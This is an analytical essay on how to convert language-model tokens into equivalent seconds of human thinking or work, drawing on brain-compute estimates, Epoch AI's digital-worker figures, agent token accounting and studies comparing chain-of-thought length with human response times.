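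Models may also do less thinking in a subjective second than people do, if 3 to 8 tokens leave out the thinking that people never put into words. Reasoning models do better when they write at length, which fits this explanation. But it is of limited use to a forecaster, because even at 93 tokens, GPT-5 is still about 20 to 110 times below the central figure for the brain.

The estimates of the brain's computing power could be too high. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a second of brain computation is enough to generate 17 to 100 tokens, which overlaps with the rate for fully spelled-out thought. Carlsmith considered the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. Some serious estimates are higher, though. Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions within a neuron's branches, and reached an upper bound of 1e19 calculations a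 second.

It would be hard to tell whether an estimate of the brain's computing power is too high or the brain is inefficient. Suppose that simulating every relevant spike takes 1e15 FLOP/s, but a clever program could produce the same behaviour with 1e13. One forecaster could say that the brain "really" does 1e13, and another that it does 1e15 and wastes most of it. A commenter on a related post made a similar objection to the whole idea of "computational equivalence", because a chip's FLOP/s rating measures the results a user can get out of it, while the brain's figure describes what goes on inside it.

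Finally, tokens may be the wrong thing to count. A model does about the same arithmetic for a comma as for a key word in an argument. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so the amount of human thought that one token replaces evidently varies by task. Counting FLOP is also flawed because it ignores memory and the speed of moving data, which Carlsmith points out are often the main limits on both AI systems and brain simulations.

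All four explanations are probably partly right, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes. The bee comparison comes closest to testing efficiency directly, and it leaves a range of at least fiftyfold. For current models, 1,700 to 10,000 tokens is better read as the number of tokens that one second of the brain's computing power could generate than as an estimate of how much thinking those tokens contain.

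### How an error in F spreads

Cotra's training formula uses the brain estimate, F, twice, because she also used it to calculate the number of parameters. She took 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter as typical for one forward pass. Multiplying this by her range of passes per subjective second gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, so a model running on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters.

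On a log scale, the middle of that range is 10 FLOP per parameter and 1e15 parameters, the version in Alexander's 2022 summary. Cotra expected developers to limit the parameter count, so she shifted her whole probability distribution for F down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30. This put the centre at 3e14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

With this method, a tenfold error in F causes a tenfold error in the parameter count. Training data grows with the parameter count to the power 0.8, so training computation grows with F to the power 1.8. If F should have been 1e15 instead of 1e16, the training requirement is about 63 times too high. Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which changes the training requirement by a factor of about 16 million. That is about as large as the difference between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon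 medians, even though she named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty.

The conversion rate also affects the parameter count. For an ordinary language model, F is twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens per subjective second. A model could reach an F of 1e16 with 1e15 parameters and five tokens per subjective second, or with 1e12 parameters and 5,000. According to the formula, the smaller model needs about 250 times fewer data points, so its training takes about 250 times less computation if F and the horizon stay the same.

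This would greatly benefit developers of reasoning models, but the formula can't show whether the two models would be equally capable. Cotra treated F as the main measure of a model's power and assumed a fairly stable ratio between F and the number of parameters, based on the networks of 2020. A small network that writes 5,000 tokens in the time a large one writes five is very different from those networks.

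### Whether a fast model is a fast thinker

The same disagreement about rates underlies a dispute over whether AI systems already think faster than people. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) argues that it is badly misleading to compare a chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second, with synapses, which typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. Some people conclude from this comparison that AI must think many millions of times faster.

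Ege Erdil argued that a chip running a typical language model could serve many users at once, but could generate each chain of thought no faster than about 50 tokens a second without losing efficiency. On the hardware he considered, one large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, took at least about 100 microseconds when the chip ran efficiently. A typical model had around 100 layers with at least two such multiplications each, and each multiplication had to wait for the one before. The 200 multiplications therefore took at least about 20 milliseconds per token.

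Erdil then made the comparison in FLOP. He estimated that a forward pass takes 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP, so a brain's 1e15 FLOP/s could run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. From this he concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people.

His conclusion depends on the choice of unit. A model writing 50 tokens a second thinks about 6 to 17 times as fast as a person if a subjective second equals 3 to 8 tokens, but 34 to 200 times slower if it equals 1,700 to 10,000 tokens.

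Several commenters preferred to judge by results. One calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least a hundred times what a developer usually writes, but conceded that much of it would be boilerplate. Erdil replied that quality has to count, because an AI developer can always make a model faster by making it smaller and worse. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5 but was faster on hard problems.

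Another commenter proposed comparing speed only on tasks that both a person and a model can do, since a model that can't solve a problem is neither faster nor slower than a person at solving it. On that basis, the commenter judged the language models of the time to be 10 to 100 times faster. Erdil objected that by this logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The commenter accepted this for arithmetic and suggested using the hardest tasks that both can do.

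That seems the better approach, because it doesn't require knowing how many FLOP a thought takes. But it doesn't give each model a single speed. Chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 needed orders of magnitude more time to match the best human players, so they were slower at that standard of play, though they might have been faster than a weaker player.

The speed of 50 tokens a second is not a lasting limit either. In *LLMs can be faster* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen points to demonstrations of specialised chips producing text with very little delay, and argues that no law of nature limits a human-level AI to human speed.

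## How many tokens a model spends per second of human work

Forecasters can also compare the tokens a model uses with the time a person needs to finish the same job, regardless of how either thinks. The conversion rate is the number of tokens the model uses on a task divided by the seconds a skilled person needs for it. For GPT-5 on software tasks, this is between 28 and 280 tokens per second of human work. That is above most of the rates based on language and far below those based on the brain's computing power, though some of the tokens counted may be text that the model only reread.

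### Dividing tokens by working time

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in an hour and a model fixes the same bug with 360,000 tokens. An hour is 3,600 seconds, so the model used 100 tokens per human second. This calculation requires no theory of thought, because it counts the two efforts as equal if both fixes work. It doesn't matter whether the developer thought in words or pictures, or whether the model first tried several approaches that failed.

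Cotra defined a subjective second by the data a person processes in it, whereas this method defines it by the work a person gets done. A more efficient model therefore gets a lower rate. If the next version fixes the bug with 180,000 tokens, the rate drops to 50 tokens per second, and each token counts for twice as much human time as before. The method also gives no rate for tasks that a model can't do, which is a problem for people forecasting transformative AI because they care most about those tasks.

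Many of the human times come from METR, an organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI *agents*. An agent is a model that repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The calculation of the rate leaves out how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it, and adds that agents typically work several times faster.

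### Epoch AI's digital workers

The best-known use of this method is Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of OpenAI's "digital workers", mentioned above. It divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day, and covers only tasks that AI could already do.

Epoch AI estimated the daily total in two ways:

- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models. They could do about 1e25 FLOP a day. At 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token, that is 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.
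- ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the models makes 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion. As a check, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day.

The figure of 80 million workers comes from dividing this total by the number of tokens in a day's inner speech, again using the language rate of 8.4 tokens a second. This calculation assumes that a GPT-5 token achieves as much as a token of human thought.

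The other approach starts from GPT-5's token use on METR tasks and doesn't need that assumption. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would cover a day's work by 2.4 million to 24 million people. Dividing the hourly figures by 3,600 gives 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work.

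Epoch AI blended the two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That median implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday, or 94 per second of human work. The near-exact match with the 93 tokens a second for inner speech spelled out in full looks like a coincidence. On a log scale, 7 million is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so inner speech of any kind seems to have had little influence on the median.

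Part of the seventyfold gap between this median and the brain-based count of 100,000 comes from the length of the working day. The brain-based count is for brains running around the clock, while the token figures are for eight-hour shifts. With eight-hour shifts, the computers could run about 350,000 brains, which shrinks the gap to twentyfold.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses prices and chip rental costs to estimate that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's figures imply about 12 minutes for the same amount of work. A factor of two or three is good agreement for estimates this rough, but both rely on METR's tasks, so they could easily share the same errors.

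### Tokens written and tokens reread

An agent's token count depends heavily on whether it includes text the model has already seen. At each step, the model rereads the whole record of the job so far before writing anything new. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and results. After 50 steps the record holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 2.55 million, because it has reread the early steps dozens of times.

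Doubling the number of steps doubles the new text but roughly quadruples the reading. If a person also needs twice as long, new tokens per human second stay the same while tokens read per human second double. A rate that includes rereading therefore rises with the length of the task even if the model works at a steady pace, which makes it a poor measure of thinking time.

Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by *caching*, or storing the results of reading a passage and reusing them at the next step. They still count the reread tokens but charge much less for them, and these tokens now make up a large part of all AI use. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, human users accounted for 1.4 trillion tokens and agents for 7.3 trillion, most of them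 reread.

The share of tokens that the model writes, rather than reads, varies widely between systems. *Tokenomics* (2026) examines 30 software projects by ChatDev, which divides work among several agents, here running on GPT-5. Input made up 53.9% of the tokens, reasoning 21.6% and other output 24.4%, so the model wrote about 46% of the total. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that staff at the research firm SemiAnalysis use about 300 input tokens for every output token in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the model writes about 0.3% of the total.

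Epoch AI's estimate doesn't make clear whether the model wrote all of the 100,000 to 1 million tokens. It prices them at GPT-5's output rate, which suggests that the model did, but METR's public data records only a single total for each run. If much of that total is text the model reread, the rate for written tokens is well below 28 to 280 per second of human work.

### Tokens in a workday

METR reported input and output tokens separately for RE-Bench, its set of research engineering problems. Milkweed quotes averages of about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens for an eight-hour run, or roughly 1,000 read and 17 written per second. The eight hours are the agent's running time, so these are rates per second of human work only if the agent achieves about as much in eight hours as a person does.

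Estimates of the number of digital workers depend heavily on which of the two counts is used. Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens per day would cover 38 million workers at 499,000 tokens per workday, but only about 640,000 at 29.5 million, the count that includes rereading. To be consistent, a calculation using the larger count would also have to include rereading in the daily total, which would then be much larger than 19 trillion.

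For office work in 2026, the most useful figures come from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts use agents to build financial models, turn spreadsheets into dashboards and review company earnings. Nishball and colleagues compare the token bill for several such jobs with the cost of the human labour they would have taken. They estimate that Claude Opus 4.7 costs an average of $0.99 per million tokens on agent work, including cheaper cached tokens. A commenter in a forum discussion of AI's energy needs read the examples as $7 to $30 of tokens for eight hours of analyst work. At $0.99 per million, that is 7 million to 30 million tokens, or 240 to 1,040 per second of human work.

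The energy estimate that prompted the discussion originally assumed about 140 million tokens per workday. Its author cut this to about 10 million after seeing these examples. Since one company's bills changed the estimate fourteenfold, there is little reason to trust the second digit of any of these numbers. The hours of human work are also uncertain, because SemiAnalysis estimated what the labour would have cost and the forum reader converted that into hours by eye.

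Nearly all of those 7 million to 30 million tokens are input. If the 300-to-1 ratio from Claude Code also holds for the analysts' jobs, the model writes only 23,000 to 100,000 tokens per workday, or 0.8 to 3.5 per human second. That is about the pace at which people type and talk. The convention suggested earlier, which counts each token once, also includes text the model reads for the first time. Nishball and colleagues say that the cache supplies over 90% of the input, so less than a tenth is new. That makes the rate at most about 25 to 107 tokens per human second.

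*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) allots each AI worker 57.6 million written tokens per 160-hour month, or exactly 100 tokens a second. This is a writing speed, and it can serve as a conversion rate only if we assume that an hour of running a model replaces an hour of a person's work. On that basis, the world had 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI had attributed to OpenAI alone a few months earlier.

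Epoch AI's newer estimate also equates an hour of agent running time with an hour of human work. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run at once on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number at 33 million to 171 million for the most capable models. Running day and night, those agents would supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality varies, so the figure measures running time more than work done. It doesn't update the rate of 28 to 280.

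Tokens per employee is a separate measure. SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 8,700 for every second of a 160-hour month. At the published examples' rate of 7 million to 30 million tokens per workday, that would be roughly 170 to 700 days of analyst work per employee per month. Either the staff delegate a very large amount of work, or much of their usage goes on jobs that need far more tokens than those examples.

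| Estimate | Tokens counted | Per eight-hour workday | Per human second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, inner speech | Words in a person's thoughts | 240,000 | 8.4 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 on software tasks | Unclear, priced as written | 800,000 to 8 million | 28 to 280 |
| RE-Bench runs, quoted by Milkweed | Written | 499,000 | 17 |
| RE-Bench runs, quoted by Milkweed | Read | 29 million | 1,000 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | Written | 2.9 million | 100 |
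| Analyst work with Opus 4.7, forum reading | All, mostly reread | 7 million to 30 million | 240 to 1,040 |
| The same work at 300 to 1 | Written | 23,000 to 100,000 | 0.8 to 3.5 |

Researchers have published many token counts, but few come with measured human times. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gives times for people and agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. We can estimate a token rate from these times by assuming a writing speed. An agent that wrote 50 to 100 tokens a second without pausing, and finished in 11.7% of the human time, would write about 6 to 12 tokens per second of human work. The true figure would be lower, because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run.

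By the same arithmetic, an agent would have to write about 240 to 2,400 tokens a second to reach Epoch AI's range with written tokens alone, much faster than most models wrote in 2025. METR's software tasks may require more tokens than these did, and some of the agents in the comparison ran on GPT-4o, which writes no long chain of thought. Still, I suspect rereading accounts for much of the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

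### Why the rate moves

The rate depends most on the kind of work. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a translator's thinking time would suggest. If a translator takes an hour over 500 words and the model writes its version directly, the model produces about 670 tokens, or 0.19 per human second. The rate for software tasks is about 150 to 1,500 times higher. A translator has to search for words and reread drafts, while a model can often write an acceptable version on the first try, but debugging requires both to search for the problem.

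Tokens per second of human work also vary between tasks of the same kind. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check the solutions. Experts had sorted the problems by how long a professional developer would need, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Problems that would take a developer longer tended to use more tokens, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour, and 11% of those rated over an hour used fewer than the average problem rated under 15 minutes.

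Those human times are broad ranges estimated by experts, so some of the mismatch may come from the experts. But token use also varied when the same model repeated the same problem. The longest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. A forecaster who measured a single run could easily get a rate twice as high as one who measured the next run, even with the same model, problem and human time.

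Differences between models were larger still. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. That is about 1,700 more tokens per human second on a 15-minute problem, and about 420 more on an hour-long one. The ranking of the models barely changed between the 230 problems that all of them solved and the 100 that none of them did, so Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' behavior. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which used fewer tokens, opened and edited fewer files. Some of the other models spent about half of these actions on files they had already viewed or changed.

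All eight models used more tokens on problems they failed to solve than on those they solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest this is probably because models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. Anyone calculating a conversion rate has to decide whether to count the tokens spent on failures. If a model uses 100 tokens per human second on each attempt and succeeds half the time, it uses an average of 200 tokens per human second of completed work, and more if failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. A rate based only on successful runs leaves out these extra tokens. Measurements of human work have the same problem, since people also abandon work and start again.

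Tool output adds tokens that have little to do with thinking. In one run that Bai and colleagues followed step by step, the cost jumped whenever the agent opened new files or ran tests. A test program that prints 10,000 tokens of results instead of 100 raises the count without making the problem harder. Users can also set many reasoning models to think for longer or shorter, so the same model can have several rates on one task. Longer runs did not reliably bring better results. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

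Newer models often need fewer tokens. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 beat its predecessor while generating less text, and SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* says Anthropic's Mythos solves the same problems with fewer tokens than Opus. But Sonnet 4.5 came out after GPT-5 and used far more. Still, a rate measured on GPT-5 in 2025 is probably too high for the best models at the end of 2026, at least on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Newer models also take on harder tasks, and nobody can compare the two generations on those.

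The amount of text in a token can also change, because developers sometimes replace a model's *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* cites Anthropic's guidance that the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens in Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. The developer Abhishek Ray measured an average of 1.325 times as many on material from Claude Code and 1.47 times as many on technical documentation. On the coding material, a rate of 100 tokens per human second would become about 133 for the same words.

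### The three rates side by side

The table gives the three conversion rates and the subjective length of a 10,000-token chain of thought under each. The figures for working time and computing power apply to GPT-5 except where the table names another source. The row for written tokens is the closer comparison for a chain of thought, but it combines the analysts' jobs with the RE-Bench runs, and neither has a properly matched human time.

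| Basis | Tokens per subjective second | 10,000 tokens in subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of language | 3 to 8 | 21 to 56 minutes |
| Speed of language, inner speech spelled out | 93 | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| Human working time, software tasks | 28 to 280 | 36 seconds to 6 minutes |
| Human working time, written tokens only (analyst work and RE-Bench) | 0.8 to 17 | 10 minutes to 3.5 hours |
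| The brain's computing power | 1,700 to 10,000 | 1 to 6 seconds |

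## Whether thinking length in models tracks thinking time in people

Each of the three conversion rates is a single number applied to easy and hard problems alike. If a second of human work corresponds to 100 tokens, a problem that takes a person ten times as long should take the model ten times as many tokens. Researchers have come close to testing this by giving people and reasoning models the same problems, timing the people and counting the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Problems that take people longer tend to produce longer chains, but the two don't generally grow in proportion, and one model may write several times as much as another on the same problems.

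### Seven kinds of problem

In November 2025, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study compared people and models on seven kinds of problem. The researchers timed people to the millisecond but did not time the models because, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they thought a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort it puts in. The subjective second ignores chip speed for much the same reason.

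Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they found the same pattern in five other downloadable models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reuses six of the seven tasks and gives the number of problems and people for each. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) gives the figures for the seventh, a set of visual puzzles called ARC.

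| Task | What people had to do | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Work out a sum | 84 | 60, across both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | Work out a sum written in words | 84 | The same 60 |
| Syllogisms | Reason from statements such as "all A are B" | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Infer how A compares with C from A with B and B with C | 84 | 310 |
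| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles | Work out how one coloured grid becomes another, then do the same to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Within a task, DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human response times at r = 0.57 on average, where 1 means the two lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. Across the averages for the seven tasks, r was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and ARC took the most.

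Later papers disagree slightly about the range within tasks. One gives 0.34 to 0.89, while another quotes 0.27 for relational reasoning.

The figure of 0.97 comes from only seven data points, ranging from simple sums to grid puzzles. The human times on ARC also include time spent editing the grid, not just thinking. Among failed human attempts, Wang found a median of 16 edits in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest.

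### Stories and offensive posts

A model might write more on a hard syllogism only because it has learned which forms of syllogism are hard. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out with problems whose form doesn't reveal their difficulty. Each problem had the beginning and end of a very short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the other is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

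The experiment used 160 such stories and 120 people, who saw 40 stories each. Longer stories took longer to read, and length correlated with response time at 0.67, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing response times with token counts. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest. Its token counts explained about 30% of the variation in human times, or 35% of what any predictor could have explained given the noise in the human data.

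Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in long reasoning, after prompting it to think step by step. Its correlation of 0.20 was the lowest of the eight, but the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 (0.33) could be due to chance. So some of the correlation may come from how any capable language model writes about a tricky story.

A single run also gives a poor measure of how much a model writes on a problem. When Arthur ran the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 25 times per story, with some randomness in its choice of words, and averaged the counts, the correlation rose from 0.41 to about 0.55. Length also varied between runs on the software problems described earlier, where the longest of four runs typically used twice as many tokens as the shortest. The studies that used one run per problem have probably understated the correlation.

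In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026), the sociologist Thomas Davidson (not the Tom Davidson who revised Cotra's forecast) used a task with no correct answers. 1,854 people in the United States each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and picked the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson controlled the difficulty by choosing which slurs appeared. The choice is easy when only one post contains a racist slur, but when both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh the topic, the author and the replies.

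People took 31% longer when the two posts matched in this way, and the models' chains were 51% to 306% longer. For single decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's token count was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged within each of the 28 combinations of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Random groups of the same size gave correlations about as low as those for single decisions, so averaging alone did not cause the rise. Token counts predicted well which kinds of decision people found slow, but only weakly predicted how long a given person would spend on a given pair.

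That probably helps explain why the seven-task study found a much higher correlation between tasks than within them. A forecaster converting one particular chain of thought into seconds is closer to the single-decision case.

### What happens on failed attempts

People and models can take longest on the same problems and still behave differently when they get stuck. Wang looked for such a difference by reanalysing data from three of the seven tasks and comparing attempts at the same problem.

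On ARC, people who solved a puzzle spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed at the same puzzle. The models instead produced longer chains on failed attempts. Wang estimates the difference between these two effects at 0.66 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 1.9. So a forecaster who calculated tokens per human second from failed attempts would get roughly twice the rate given by successful ones, even on the same puzzles. The factor is about 1.5 for intuitive reasoning and about 2.6 for relational reasoning. But each model made only five to eight errors in relational reasoning, and when Wang analysed people and models separately there, successful attempts were longer for both.

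The likely explanation is that some people give up early, whereas models keep writing. This can't fully explain the human pattern, since some of the failed human attempts involved a lot of work. Each model also tried each puzzle only once, so part of the pattern among models could come from weaker models being wordier. But the difference between models and people also appears when Wang analyzes each model separately.

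This matters particularly for ARC, because the models failed most of its puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of its 298 scorable puzzles wrong, and QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 wrong. An average of their token counts that includes failures mostly measures how long they continue without finding the answer. The rankings of ARC puzzles by how long they took models and people were also only weakly correlated, at 0.16 to 0.30.

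### The dispute in PNAS

The journal published three critical letters, and de Varda and colleagues answered each of them.

Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and used the analogy of a bird and a car. One could add that both take longer to travel farther, but this doesn't show that they move in the same way. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in how much effort problems require, which needs explaining even if the mechanisms differ. Both points seem right, and a forecaster can accept both because converting tokens into seconds doesn't require the model to think the way a person does, any more than comparing a developer's hours with an agent's tokens did.

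In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) raise an objection that is more damaging to a conversion rate. They made GPT-OSS-120B write longer or shorter chains of thought, or none at all, on six of the tasks, and its accuracy hardly changed on five. They also compared 12 sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model used about the same number of tokens for both. They suggested that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with long solutions, and that the extra text needn't reflect extra work.

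In their reply, de Varda and colleagues argued that chains of thought are linked to accuracy and that their length follows several known sources of difficulty. Hu and Wang tested four of these in arithmetic, such as carrying a digit or adding three numbers instead of two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the version that is harder for people. The accuracy result may also reflect the tasks more than the models. Wang left arithmetic out because every reasoning model was already close to a perfect score, which left little room for extra thinking to help. On Arthur's stories, GPT-OSS-20B did better at high effort than at low effort on the third that people found hardest (69% against 54%), but not on the easiest third.

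Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment by Hu and others that also seems to weaken the imitation argument. It tested *distilled* models, which learn by copying a stronger model's written reasoning. The average correlation fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the distilled ones. It should have held if copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the match with people. Reinforcement learning seems to contribute something beyond what models learn by copying.

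None of this makes a constant rate fit the two-digit sums. A constant rate requires the extra text to be proportional to the extra time people take, and a model can write more on the harder sum every time but still add far too little.

In the remaining letter, Yueqing Hu, later the first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, raised the concern that a chain of thought may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues answered that the text need not be an accurate record for its length to follow difficulty, just as people's spoken accounts of their own thinking can be inaccurate. That answer is fair for the correlation, but a conversion rate also requires any padding to be a steady share of the text. Wang's results suggest that this share varies. At the same length, failed chains in relational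 reasoning repeated earlier wording more than successful ones did, and failed chains on ARC contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually".

### From a correlation to a rate

A simple formula shows what a constant rate would require:

tokens = a × time^b

In the equation tokens = a × time^b, time is how many seconds a person takes, a is the number of tokens the model writes on a one-second problem, and b describes how quickly the chain grows as problems take people longer. Dividing both sides by time gives the conversion rate in tokens per second, a × time^(b − 1). This rate is the same for every problem only if b is 1, and the same for every task, model and effort setting only if a is also the same for all of them.

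A correlation reveals neither number. The table gives invented token counts for three models on four problems.

| Human time | Model A (a = 100, b = 1) | Model B (a = 20, b = 1.5) | Model C (a = 200, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 tokens, 100 per second | 20 tokens, 20 per second | 200 tokens, 200 per second |
| 4 seconds | 400 tokens, 100 per second | 160 tokens, 40 per second | 400 tokens, 100 per second |
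| 25 seconds | 2,500 tokens, 100 per second | 2,500 tokens, 100 per second | 1,000 tokens, 40 per second |
| 100 seconds | 10,000 tokens, 100 per second | 20,000 tokens, 200 per second | 2,000 tokens, 20 per second |

Most of these studies compare the logarithms of tokens and times, so a doubling counts equally at any length. On that scale, the token counts of all three models have a correlation of exactly 1 with human time. With the raw numbers, the correlations for B and C are still 0.99 and 0.98. Yet the conversion rate rises tenfold for B and falls tenfold for C.

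Real data also have scatter. Suppose that, within a task, log token counts and log times have equal variance and a correlation of 0.57. The variance of their difference is then 2 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.86, times the variance of the log times. The square root of 0.86 is about 0.93, so a forecaster who converts every chain at the best constant rate makes errors only about 7% smaller than one who ignores the chains and predicts the same typical time for every problem.

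### What the slopes look like

Davidson is unusual in publishing slopes as well as correlations. For single decisions, a 1% longer chain of thought was associated with a 0.09% to 0.28% longer response time, depending on the model. Taking the reciprocals of these slopes suggests a b of about 4 to 11. But noise flattens such slopes, and most of the variation here is noise. Predicting tokens from times for the same decisions would give a b of roughly 0.1 to 0.4, so the single-decision data can't settle whether b is above or below 1.

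The experiment's deliberate changes in difficulty are more useful, because they average out most of that noise. Dividing the effect on tokens by the effect on time, both in logarithms, gives an estimate of b:

- For pairs with the same slur, people took 31% longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 51% more tokens, which makes b about 1.5. Qwen 3.5 9B used 306% more, which makes it about 5.
- For pairs with no slur in either post, people took 69% longer than on the most lopsided pairs. Gemini used 109% more tokens and Qwen 1,009% more, so b is about 1.4 and 4.6.
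- For a homophobic slur against a racist one, people took 26% longer than on the most lopsided pairs, but Grok 4 used over ten times as many tokens. That makes b about 11, and the number of tokens per human second more than nine times as high.

These estimates are probably too high, because response times include reading the posts and clicking on an answer. If reading and clicking took half of each person's time and didn't vary with difficulty, a 31% rise in response time would mean a rise of about 62% in thinking time. The first estimate for Gemini would then fall to about 0.9 and the one for Qwen to about 2.9. A constant rate is therefore possible for Gemini on this task, but Qwen would need a much larger correction to fit one.

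Other research points to a b below 1. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models tend to write far too much on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones. On trivial problems, their answers can be tens or hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary language models, with little improvement. Marjanovic et al. report in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1 tends to keep returning to ideas it has already explored, and that thinking past a "sweet spot" can make its answers worse. If a model spends hundreds of tokens on a sum that a person does at a glance, its rate will be very high for that sum and lower for anything harder.

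The value of b matters more the further a forecaster extrapolates. People in Arthur's experiment spent less than 14 seconds on each story, while forecasts of transformative AI deal with work that takes hours or months. A ten-hour task takes a person 3,600 times as long as a ten-second one. The number of tokens per second of human time would be 60 times as high for the longer task if b were 1.5, and about a fifth as high if b were 0.8.

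The other number, a, clearly differs between models. On Davidson's pairs, OpenAI's o3 averaged 304 tokens per decision and Qwen averaged 2,101. Both were compared with the same people's response times, so the conversion rate for Qwen is about seven times the rate for o3, even though every model's averages correlated with human times at 0.85 or more. Different tokenizers may explain some of this gap, but probably not much of it.

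### What the effort setting does

If raising a model's effort setting doubled the length of every chain of thought, the problems would stay in the same order and the correlation with human times would not change, but both *a* and the conversion rate would double.

Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort settings. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at all three settings, and the average correlation within tasks barely changed. They take this as evidence that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the setting only limits the total. Their statistical tests favoured no effect of the setting, but with only 12 combinations of model and task, the tests were too weak to establish this.

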